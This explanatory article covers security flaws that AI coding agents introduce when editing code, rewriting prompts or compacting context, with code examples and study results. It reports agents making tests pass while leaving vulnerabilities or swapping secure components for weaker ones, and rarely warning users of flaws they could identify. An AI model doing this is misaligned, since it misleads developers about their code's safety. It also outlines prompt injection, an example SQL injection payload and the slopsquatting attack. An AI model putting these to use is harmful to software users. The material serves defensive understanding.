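# Security risks when an AI model changes a user's code or prompts

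## What does it mean for an AI model to alter a user's code or prompt?

AI systems that help people write software often change existing text. They edit working programs, reword a user's request before a model acts on it, and replace long conversations with summaries. Any of these changes can remove a protection or add a flaw. The harm is usually accidental, and the person relying on the result often has no reason to look for it.

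### Models, prompts and agents

Such a system is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue text. Software converts the input into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model then produces further tokens one at a time, and the software converts them back into text.

A prompt is all the text that a model receives as input, which is usually much more than the message the user types. Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes what its prompts contain in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Before the user's message, Codex adds a description of which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions the user has saved, and a note of the current folder. OpenAI's server puts a system message and a list of available tools before all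 of that. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight its content should have.

An agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop with tools. The model replies to a prompt with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding software (the "harness") carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides this loop into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

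Consider a user who asks a coding agent to fix an export button that fails for customers with accented names. One cycle might go like this:

1. The agent searches the project for the export function and reads the files that contain it.
2. It proposes a patch, meaning a set of changes to the existing code, and writes the changes into the files.
3. It runs the project's tests, and one fails because another function expected the old text format.
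4. The error message goes into the prompt, the model revises the patch, and the agent runs the tests again.
5. The tests pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the fault.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives a similar example. A user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads, edits, tests and then "hands back something it believes works". That belief is based mostly on the tests passing.

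Every pass through the loop lengthens the prompt, because the earlier messages, tool calls and outputs all go back in. The limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can take into account in one call. Some long tasks reach this limit. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls to answer a single message, and Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, note that one run of some research benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models can hold.

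### How much code AI now writes

Coding agents are now in common use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, in which 68% used coding agents at work every day and 90% at least weekly. JetBrains sells programming tools, including AI ones. It weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products, which should reduce the bias towards its customers but may not remove it.

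Developers who use agents daily may give them only small jobs, so the share of code that agents write also matters. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, developers estimated that agents had written an average of about 47% of the previous month's code in full. They attributed 38% to people with some AI assistance and 27% to people working alone. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so these self-reported figures are also rough. Only around 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code.

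The best-known company figure comes from Google, whose chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. He did not explain how the code was counted, and "AI-generated" could cover anything from a completed line to a finished patch. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai called the number "meaningless" later that year because AI by then influenced every part of the code that Google touched.

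Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cite both the 68% and the 75% in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* as reasons to study the security of what agents write. They add that developers review the changes at a decreasing rate. Neither figure shows whether this is true, because the survey result concerns use, and Pichai described code that engineers had approved but didn't say how closely they had read it.

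### Edits, rewritten prompts and summaries

The alterations differ a good deal in what the user can see of them. An edit to code is the most visible. Coding tools commonly present it as a diff, a line-by-line display of what a patch removes (marked with a minus sign) and adds (marked with a plus). Suppose that a user asks an agent to let an upload page accept larger files, and the diff looks like this:

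```diff
- MAX_UPLOAD_MB = 5
+ MAX_UPLOAD_MB = 50
- check_file_type(upload)
```

The first two lines make the change the user wanted. The last line deletes a check that the user didn't mention in the request. The deletion is visible in the diff, but a reader may well miss it in a patch of several hundred lines.

Prompt rewriting happens earlier, before the model that does the task receives anything. Software, which may itself use a model, replaces or expands what the user typed. A user might write "tidy up the login code", and the rewritten request might read "Refactor the login module, remove redundant code and simplify the error handling". The rewritten request is more specific and will often get a better result, but it also includes deletions the user did not ask for. Unless the product displays the rewritten text, the user sees only the original request and the result, and cannot tell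 whether a surprising deletion came from the rewriting step or from the model that followed it. Prompt rewriting goes further than Codex's prompt assembly, which adds other instructions around the user's message but does not change its wording.

Compaction happens during a session, when the conversation approaches the limit of the context window (typically at 90–95% of it, according to Salle and colleagues). The harness asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary. For example, a user might open a session with "Fix the failing tests, and ask me before you delete anything". Some hours later the summary might read: "Task: fix failing tests. 14 of 20 now pass; the rest are in the payments folder." This summary keeps the task but omits the instruction to ask before deleting. An agent can often recover its goal and progress from files on disk,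 but a rule that the user stated only in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

After compaction, the user's sentence may still be on the screen even though the model no longer receives it. The user also cannot always inspect what replaced it. Bolin recounts that in early versions of Codex, the user typed a command to start compaction, which produced a written summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that he describes as "opaque".

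The effects also last for different lengths of time. A code edit stays in the program until somebody changes it again, and it affects everyone who uses the program. A rewritten prompt affects one request, and a summary affects the rest of the session. Prompts and summaries do damage only through what the agent writes, deletes or runs next, so a fault in a summary can look like a fault in the code.

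### Vulnerabilities and injection

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner meant to prevent, such as showing one customer another customer's invoices. Security researchers sort vulnerabilities by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE that gives each type a number. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal, where a crafted file name makes a program read or write outside the intended folder. A separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual cases in particular products. Studies of AI-written code use CWE numbers to classify a model's mistakes and CVE entries as real examples to test it on.

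Several common attacks are forms of code injection, in which a program runs outside data as part of its own code or of a database query. For example, a website's search box may build a query by pasting in whatever the visitor types. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, instead of a surname, the database executes it. The usual remedy is to send the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as something to look up.

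The counterpart for language models is prompt injection, which is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction. Agents are exposed to it because the loop appends tool outputs to the prompt, so a sentence hidden in a downloaded file arrives alongside the user's request. Roles establish whose instructions take priority, but they separate instructions from data less firmly than a properly built database query does. Injection attempts rarely worked, however, in the trials reported in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a comparison of LLM agents that handle network protocols. Those trials placed instruction-like text inside internet address records, in some cases encoded and in others posing as a message from an administrator.

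A flaw that a model introduces can arise by accident or be planted deliberately. Sun and colleagues, who study how agents copy weaknesses from existing code into new code, leave deliberate planting outside their scope but observe that it would exploit the same mechanism. An intruder can use either kind of flaw equally well, but an accidental one lacks some of the clues that defenders usually look for. There is no malicious author to identify and no hostile message to block, because the change came from a tool the user chose, in response to an honest request.

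### Working code and secure code

A program works if it does what its intended users need, but it is secure only if it also refuses what it ought to refuse, so the two properties need different tests. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) uses both kinds for web applications. The functional tests perform ordinary tasks with the correct permissions and check that they succeed. The security tests send hostile requests and check that the application denies them and that nothing has changed in the database or the files. Everyday test suites consist mostly of functional tests because people write tests for the features they set out to build.

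*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that passed every available test but left the vulnerability in place. The agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from outside input and ran it, which is a form of code injection. The patch limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the original call. The tests missed this because they all used harmless input. The paper's term for such a case is "silent failure". The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the case is better evidence of what tests can miss than of how current agents perform.

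Newer models still write code that passes its tests but is open to attack. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble network messages from fragments, and all three passed all the public tests. Attacks using overlapping fragments succeeded against them in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The task notes listed the rule about overlaps, but the tests checked only for correct reassembly. Under a different set-up, the same model wrote three programs that did check for overlaps, and the attacks succeeded in 0 of 9, 2 of 9 and 0 of 9 attempts.

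*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) measured how often AI agents write code that works and how often that code is also secure. It used 450 tasks in seven programming languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Six agents received specifications that described the required functions without mentioning security, and hidden tests then checked their code for both function and security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attacks on 25.1%. The paper counts the two together because a program that does nothing would pass every security test. These percentages do not apply to everyday programming, because every task involves code where an earlier version of the software had a serious flaw, the selection favoured difficult cases, and the agents were filling in missing code,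 not altering code that already worked.

Security tests can prove that a vulnerability exists, but as Sun and colleagues point out, they can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. Functional tests can lead an agent to make code less secure, because it keeps changing the code until they pass. *When Talk Isn't Code* reports that attacks succeeded 25% of the time on a web-protocol program that MiniMax-2.5 wrote without tests, and 42% of the time when the model had test feedback and passed all the functional tests. The rate was 25% again in a third set-up, so the evidence for this effect is weak, but it is plausible, as the paper suggests, that an agent repairing code until the tests pass can introduce a new weakness in the lines it repairs.

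## How can an edit to working code open a security hole?

A program's protections are mostly ordinary lines of code, such as a condition that compares two account numbers or a call to a password library. A model that rewrites a function to add a feature can therefore delete, weaken or bypass a protection even though the feature works as requested. An edit can also introduce a flaw by copying insecure code from another part of the project or by adding a package that the program did not use before.

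### A check disappears

Suppose that a web shop lets customers open their invoices. Before returning an invoice, the program compares its owner with the person asking:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice
```

The page is slow, and the shop's developer asks an agent to speed it up. The agent adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each invoice in memory so that the program need not fetch it from the database again:

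```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    if invoice_id in cache:
        return cache[invoice_id]
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
    cache[invoice_id] = invoice
    return invoice
```

The edit adds three lines and deletes none. The ownership check is still there, but the new lines come before it and return any invoice already in the cache. Once the owner has opened invoice 1001, the function returns it to anyone who asks for it. If the shop numbers its invoices in sequence, a customer could open other customers' cached invoices by changing the number in the address bar. A test that requests somebody else's invoice could miss the fault, because the check still works while the cache is empty.

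An edit can also delete a security check, such as the file-type check in the earlier upload example. A model might do this because the check looks redundant or because removing it makes a failing test pass.

### A weaker component replaces a secure one

A well-built program does not store its users' passwords. It stores a hash, a string computed from the password that is very hard to turn back into it, and at login it hashes what the user typed and compares the results. Suppose that a program uses Argon2, a hashing method made for passwords, and that an agent cannot install the Argon2 library in its test environment. It could get the tests running again by switching to a function that comes with Python:

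```diff
- stored = argon2_hasher.hash(password)
+ stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

If an edit replaces Argon2 password hashing with plain SHA-256 and updates the login code to match, the right password still works and a wrong one still fails. But a thief who copies the database can now guess the passwords much faster. Argon2 is deliberately slow and uses a lot of memory, whereas a single graphics card can try billions of SHA-256 guesses per second. Argon2 libraries also mix a random value into each hash, so two users with the same password get different hashes. The replacement code doesn't, so the thief can check each guess against every account at once.

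Using a program doesn't reveal that an edit has weakened how it stores passwords, so some of Sun and colleagues' security tests searched an application's stored data directly for readable passwords and weak hashes. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) reports similar substitutions in real projects, where the model Llama 3.3 sometimes replaced existing components with simpler, less secure ones while fixing a fault.

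### Customer input becomes part of a database query

Some requests practically invite a model to give up a secure technique, because the technique does not fit what the user wants. Sorting a list is a common case. Consider a shop's order history page, where customers can choose to see only the orders with a certain status:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT order_date, total FROM orders "
    "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ?",
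    [customer_id, status])
```

Each question mark is a placeholder, the usual defense against code injection. The database determines the query's table, columns and conditions before it reads the customer's values. If somebody sends `x' OR '1'='1`, a classic attack that tries to add a condition to the query, the database searches for orders with that exact text as their status and finds none.

The developer now asks an agent to let customers choose which column to sort by. The agent may first try another placeholder, `ORDER BY ?`, but a placeholder can only stand for a value. A column name is part of the query's structure, and the database needs it before it can plan the search. If the program supplies the value "total", a typical database sorts every row by the same piece of text, the word "total", which does not put the rows in any useful order. Others reject the query. Either way the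 new sorting test fails, and the agent looks for something that will pass:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT order_date, total FROM orders "
    "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ? "
    "ORDER BY " + sort,
    [customer_id, status])
```

Sorting now works. The two original placeholders are still in place, which makes the query look safe at a glance. But the text in `sort` comes from the customer's browser, and the program joins it to the query before the database reads either. A menu on the page that offers only "date" and "total" doesn't help, because anyone can send the request by hand with different text. An attacker might send this:

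```sql
CASE WHEN (SELECT substr(email, 1, 1)
           FROM customers WHERE id = 1) = 'a'
     THEN total ELSE -total END
```

Nothing in the query marks this part as coming from a customer, so the database runs it. It looks up the first character of customer 1's email address. If that character is "a", it sorts the attacker's own orders from cheapest to most expensive, and otherwise from most expensive to cheapest. The attacker never sees the address, but the order of the list shows whether the guess was right. A script that tries 40 possible characters for each position needs at most 800 requests to recover an address of 20 characters. The same method works on any table the program can read. The condition on `customer_id` does not prevent it, because it limits which orders the page lists and does not affect the query inside the brackets.

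The repair is a fixed list of allowed columns:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "order_date", "total": "total"}
column = SORT_COLUMNS.get(sort, "order_date")

db.execute(
    "SELECT order_date, total FROM orders "
    "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ? "
    "ORDER BY " + column,
    [customer_id, status])
```

The program still adds text to the query, but now it can add only text that the programmer wrote. The customer's input only selects an entry from the list, and anything that isn't on the list produces the default order. The choice between ascending and descending order also needs a list, because placeholders can't stand for those keywords.

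Other plausible repairs leave the customer's text in the query, so an attack may still work. Removing quotation marks would stop the attack above, but the attacker could avoid needing them by comparing character codes, which are plain numbers. Limiting the length of the input may also fail because a shorter attack could fit.

### The program takes a different path

Changing a single word can alter a program's control flow, which is the order in which its lines run, including when a loop repeats and when it stops. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes a failure at sketch.dev, a maker of AI coding tools. An LLM was refactoring one of the company's programs, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. The model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed a "break" to a "continue". This turned a step that should have recorded an error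 into an endless loop, and the system crashed.

"Break" ends a loop, while "continue" skips to its next round. A simplified loop (not sketch.dev's own code) has the same fault:

```diff
  while True:
      try:
          job = fetch_next_job()
          run(job)
      except ConnectionError:
          log("connection lost")
-         break
+         continue
```

The original program records a lost connection and leaves the loop. The edited version keeps retrying without a pause and records each failure until the connection is restored.

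The sketch.dev failure was an outage, not a break-in. Schneier reports no attacker and no stolen data, and calls it a failure of "processing integrity", meaning roughly that the system did not process its work correctly. According to the team's post-mortem, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, code reviewers missed the small change, which was part of a larger move of code. The post-mortem's author had seen this kind of error long before LLMs existed.

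There is still reason to expect this from models, because they often generate moved lines again, token by token, and any line can come out slightly different. A person normally cuts and pastes code, which leaves the text unchanged. The tool's developers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. David Leppik, a reader commenting under Schneier's post, describes their remedy as letting the AI copy and paste.

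The same kind of slip can open a security hole if it lands in code that decides who gets in:

```diff
  for rule in access_rules:
      if rule.blocks(user):
-         return False
+         continue
  return True
```

Before the edit, a single matching rule turns a user away. After it, the loop skips every rule that should have blocked the user, so the function admits everyone. People who have permission notice no difference. An endless loop can also become a security problem if an outsider can trigger the error on purpose and take the service down.

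### A protection covers only some of the routes

Programs often reach the same data by several routes, and an edit may protect one and forget another. In this example, a web page and a programming interface (API) used by a mobile app both export the customer list:

```python
def load_customers(user):
    require_admin(user)
    return db.all_customers()

def export_page(user):
    return as_table(load_customers(user))

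def export_api(user):
    return as_json(load_customers(user))
```

A developer asks an agent to separate the database code from the permission rules, which is a sensible piece of tidying. The agent moves the check out of the shared function and into the page:

```python
def load_customers():
    return db.all_customers()

def export_page(user):
    require_admin(user)
    return as_table(load_customers())

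def export_api(user):
    return as_json(load_customers())
```

The check is correct, and anyone who tests the page will see it turn away ordinary users. But the mobile app's route now gives the whole customer list to any user who requests it. To avoid this, the agent would have to find every call to `load_customers` and add the check there. A text search easily finds the two calls in this example, but it can miss one that a scheduled task makes through a configuration file, or one in a separate project.

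The edit also makes later mistakes more likely, because each new export feature now needs its own check. While the check was in the shared function, any new feature that used the function would have been protected automatically.

### The agent copies a flaw that is already there

Coding agents read the surrounding project before they write, which helps them to use its functions correctly and match its style. They may pick up its mistakes in the same way. Sun and colleagues give an example from OpenSC, an open-source program for smart cards. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to complete a function that takes the path of a parent folder and appends a two-byte file number. Code for another type of card, in a neighbouring file, already did almost the same thing. In one version of the project, that neighbouring code first checked whether there was room for two more bytes. In simplified form:

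```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.length >= MAX_LENGTH - 2)
    return ERROR;
append_two_bytes(path, file_id);
```

In the other version, the researchers had removed the check. The agent read the neighbouring code and followed it both times. Its function rejected a path that was too long when the neighbouring code included the check. In the version without the check, the function wrote the two bytes whether or not they fitted, and an input known to trigger the flaw crashed the program. The task description was the same both times and did not mention path length.

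The full study tested whether this happens regularly by giving agents identical tasks and varying only the security of the existing code. In 96 tasks, an agent wrote a new web application from a specification, in a project that might already contain up to five finished applications. The new application did not depend on the others, and the default prompt did not mention them. The remaining tasks used 20 places in real C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg, that once had a memory flaw like the one in OpenSC. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked agents to fill it in, once when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and once when it was insecure.

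| | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96 | 20 pairs |
| Agents | 3 | 5 |
| Comparison | Insecure neighbours against no neighbours | Insecure similar code against secure similar code |
| Average fall in correct and secure results | 3.4 percentage points | 35.4 percentage points |
| Range across agents | 2.1 to 4.5 points | 25.0 to 49.0 points |

These differences are percentage points, although the paper prints them with a per cent sign. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, succeeded in 91.0% of its C and C++ attempts with secure surroundings and 42.0% with insecure ones, a fall of 49.0 points, or more than half of the original rate.

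The two averages also have different baselines. Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbours lowered the web applications' results by 3.4 points and secure neighbours raised them by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points. The C and C++ tasks had no empty-project comparison, so their 35.4-point gap includes any help the secure examples gave. It is still several times larger than the gap for the web applications. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents had to read the surrounding C and C++ code to complete the task but could have ignored the neighbouring web applications.

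These results don't show how often ordinary edits go wrong. The researchers chose only 20 tasks, all in C or C++, where a serious flaw had existed and similar code was available to copy. They counted a result as a success if the project could still be built and one known attack input did not crash it, which is a limited test of whether the new code works. The comparison is still convincing because the task stayed the same and every agent did worse when the surrounding code was insecure.

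Agents mostly copied particular patterns and did not become careless in general. Flaws in the neighbouring web applications had little consistent effect when they were of types that could not occur in the new application. Telling agents to follow the project's style, which many developers would consider good practice, widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about copying bugs, or reminding them about security in general, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, so it seems to have made agents rely less on existing code, whether secure or flawed.

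The researchers then tested whether three agents (GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) could identify and explain flaws in C and C++ code they had written. They asked two questions, each in a separate continuation of the original conversation. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, their answers attributed it to following other code with a similar flaw in 76.5% of cases.

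An agent's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence by itself, because the model produces it afterwards and it may not describe what led to the code. Here the explanations agree with the experiment, which changed only the surrounding code. The answers about bugs suggest that the agents often knew how to avoid the flaw but did not apply that knowledge while writing. They also rarely warned of the flaw in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of the cases where its code was vulnerable, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

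Sun and colleagues worry that copying could compound, because each copied flaw becomes another example for the next edit. They measured only a single step, so this remains a prediction. Results from the web tasks give it some support, since five insecure neighbours did more harm than one.

### The new package does not exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people publish. Python programmers get them mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. An edit that adds a feature often adds a package, and a model sometimes makes up the name:

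```diff
  requests
+ INVENTED-NAME
```

The capital letters replace a plausible name that no package has, because a real example could help an attacker. Researchers call a model's use of such a name a package hallucination. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the mistake does no further harm. But an attacker can register the name first, which is known as slopsquatting.

The attacker needs no access to the model's developer or to the victim. Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker asks a model for many pieces of code, notes which package names are missing from the registry, and uploads malicious packages under those names. Later, a developer asks a similar question, the model suggests the same name, and the installation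 command fetches the attacker's package. The malicious code can run during installation, before the developer has used the package. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160.

The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, and they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. In their main experiment, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code and recommended 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

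Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. These figures come from a revised version of his paper, which checks names against the live registries and replaces higher rates from earlier versions. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. The best of the five was no better than the best model of 2024. That comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took the names from the code. He also tested the models without the tools that would let an agent look up a name.

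Small models that people run on their own computers can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. One model with about 1.5 billion parameters made up nearly half of the packages it named across all its answers.

Attackers do not appear to be exploiting most of these names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, somebody registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved a name so that attackers could not use it. He also found that models still suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, even after the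 registries had removed it. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

Checking that a package exists is not enough to catch the attack, because a successful attacker has already registered it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for suspicious package names and found that half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A low-quality package may be harmless, but it is not the one the developer needed. Registered names are a particular problem for agents. When a package doesn't exist, the error message prompts an agent to try something else, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent carries on with its task.

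## How often do AI edits introduce vulnerabilities?

The measured share of AI edits that introduce vulnerabilities ranges from under 1% to more than half, depending on the task and on what the researchers counted. In the largest study of ordinary bug fixes, an older model added a confirmed vulnerability on about 6 problems per 1,000. On tasks where a programmer had once made a security mistake, most of the working code that agents wrote was insecure. None of these studies randomly sampled the edits people accept in everyday work, so they don't show how often those edits introduce vulnerabilities.

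### What the percentages count

Suppose an agent makes 50 edits, ten to each of five applications, and two of the edits, both to the same application, add four flaws between them. Then 4% of the edits added at least one flaw, 20% of the applications gained one, and the agent added eight flaws per 100 edits. If the agent had made 500 edits and only those two had added flaws, the rates per edit would fall to 0.4% and 0.8 flaws per 100 edits, but 20% of the applications would still have gained a flaw. A rate per application is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a single edit unless the researchers also report how many edits each application received.

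Vulnerability rates per sample can count the same flaw more than once. A sample can be a whole program that a model has already revised several times, and a flaw that survives from one round to the next is counted each time, although only one edit introduced it.

The number of vulnerabilities reported also depends on how researchers confirm them. In July 2026 the security company Theori scanned 28 applications that AI agents had built and got 8,827 detections, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. After Theori merged the duplicates and wrote working exploits to confirm the rest, 434 remained, about one-twentieth of the original count.

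### Bug fixes by models and by developers

The largest comparison with human programmers comes from Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), discussed earlier. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports ("issues") from open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that developers made in response. Llama 3.3 wrote patches for the training set of about 19,000 issues and the test set of 2,294. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, wrote patches for the test set only. The researchers gave both models the files that the developers had changed, so neither had to locate the fault.

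To find new flaws, the researchers ran three static-analysis tools on every file before and after the patch. These tools search code for known patterns of weakness without running it. The researchers kept a patch for review only if at least two tools reported new problems in the same file. One researcher then read the remaining cases and discarded the false alarms.

Across the two sets combined, Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, spread over 131 of the 21,294 issues (0.6%). The developers' patches for the same issues introduced 12 (0.06%). This result is now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. The test set allows a comparison with other systems, including four agents:

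| Who wrote the patches | New vulnerabilities | Issues affected, out of 2,294 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 |
| HoneyComb (agent) | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover (agent) | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent (agent) | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands (agent) | 44 | 11 |

The difference of one vulnerability between GPT-5.4 nano and the developers is too small to be meaningful, as are the differences between most of the agents and the developers. The agents also used old models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for SWE-agent). They resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, so many of the patches in this comparison did not fix the issue.

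OpenHands stands out, with 22 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers, but three issues account for 35 of its 44. The number of issues affected was between five and six times the developers' number. On one of the three issues, OpenHands produced a diff of more than 500,000 lines. On another issue, in the web framework Django, it replaced the framework's own query code with hand-written SQL and pasted column names straight into it, the same weakness as in the earlier sorting example.

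The elevenfold gap between Llama 3.3 and the developers may partly reflect code review. The developers' patches are the final versions that the projects accepted, so most had probably been reviewed, whereas the model's patches are raw output. A fairer comparison of finished patches would let a reviewer correct both.

The filtering may also have widened the gap. Before it, the tools had raised 1,440 warnings about Llama's patches and 1,398 about the developers'. (The paper's counts for the individual tools add up to 1,768 and 1,105 instead, which is still much closer than eleven to one.) One tool, Semgrep, reported 323 problems in Llama's code and only 9 in the developers', so a flaw in a developer's patch was less likely to get a second tool's vote. When the researchers reread 60 discarded warnings, they found six new insecure patterns, four of them in developers' patches. The filter therefore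 removed real flaws on both sides, but the sample is too small to correct the ratio, and the developers' code may really have been that much safer.

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, compared code from people and models in a more natural setting. They scanned 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News, then checked the most suspicious ones by hand. In their first analysis, in October 2024, they confirmed 10 vulnerabilities in code that users had pasted in and 22 in code that the model had written. In September 2025 the figures were 25 and 31.

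All the generated code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this is not a sign that newer models had caught up with people. The second analysis differs because it covered more conversations. In the added batch, the generated code and the developers' code had 14 vulnerabilities each, while in the original batch the generated code still had more, 17 against 11. Belozerov and colleagues conclude that generated code is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as developers' code. Their comparison does not establish that, because it counts flaws without adjusting for the amount of code from each side. People may also be more likely to paste code into a chat when something is wrong with it.

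### Repairs of known vulnerabilities

An edit that is meant to close a security hole can fail by leaving the hole open or by creating another. These failures have different consequences, and one widely reported figure combines them. It comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), published in August. The company asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. Each model made 540 attempts at each one, with prompts that varied in how much they explained and whether the explanation was correct. After removing 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix, 1Password classified the remaining 6,080:

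| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but also changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

Only 4.5% of the patches added a new vulnerability, according to the full paper as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. That leaves about 49% that neither fixed the original vulnerability nor added one. These patches leave the program roughly as exposed as before, but they can still do harm if the developer assumes they worked and stops looking.

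The middle group consists of changes that nobody asked for. Some patches rejected valid input as well as malicious input. Others replaced an allowlist, which lists what a program will accept, with a denylist, which lists what it will refuse. A denylist stops only the attacks its author thought of, so such a patch can weaken a program without containing a vulnerability that anyone can yet identify. More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were similarly fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous function but left the function in place.

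Good information helped, but not as much as one might expect. With only correct guidance the share of complete fixes rose to 31%, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15%. (flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the paper for correct guidance, so the two accounts probably use different groups of patches or definitions of success.)

flyingpenguin is a hostile critic and accuses the company of knowingly publishing false figures. That charge goes too far, since the problems it lists are ones that the paper itself reports. But they do affect the results. The two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, the graders used the maintainers' first official fix as the model answer, and that fix contained a bug which the maintainers corrected in the next change. The models' patches repeated the bug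 248 times, and the graders caught 24 of them. If the other 224 all count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%. The share of complete fixes is probably too high as well, because the graders passed many Chrome patches that had only moved the vulnerability to another part of the code.

The test did not compare the models with humans. The Linux episode suggests that such a comparison would be useful, because the maintainers' own first attempt was defective. The tasks were also harder than most repairs, since 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose fixes involve several files, functions or code paths. 1Password has since acknowledged criticism that its default tool settings and cost limits may have reduced the models' performance.

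Models do much better on easier material. Belozerov and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to find and repair 56 vulnerabilities in short code snippets, where scanners had been able to find the flaws. GPT-4.1 repaired 42, Claude Opus 4.1 repaired 43 and GPT-5 repaired 44, or 75% to 79%. A year earlier, GPT-4o had repaired 17 of 32, or 53%. The newer models may have seen the paper and its data in training, because the researchers had put both online between the two tests. In one case, every model rewrote a function that was already safe, apparently because the prompt had told it to look for security problems.

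### New features in existing projects

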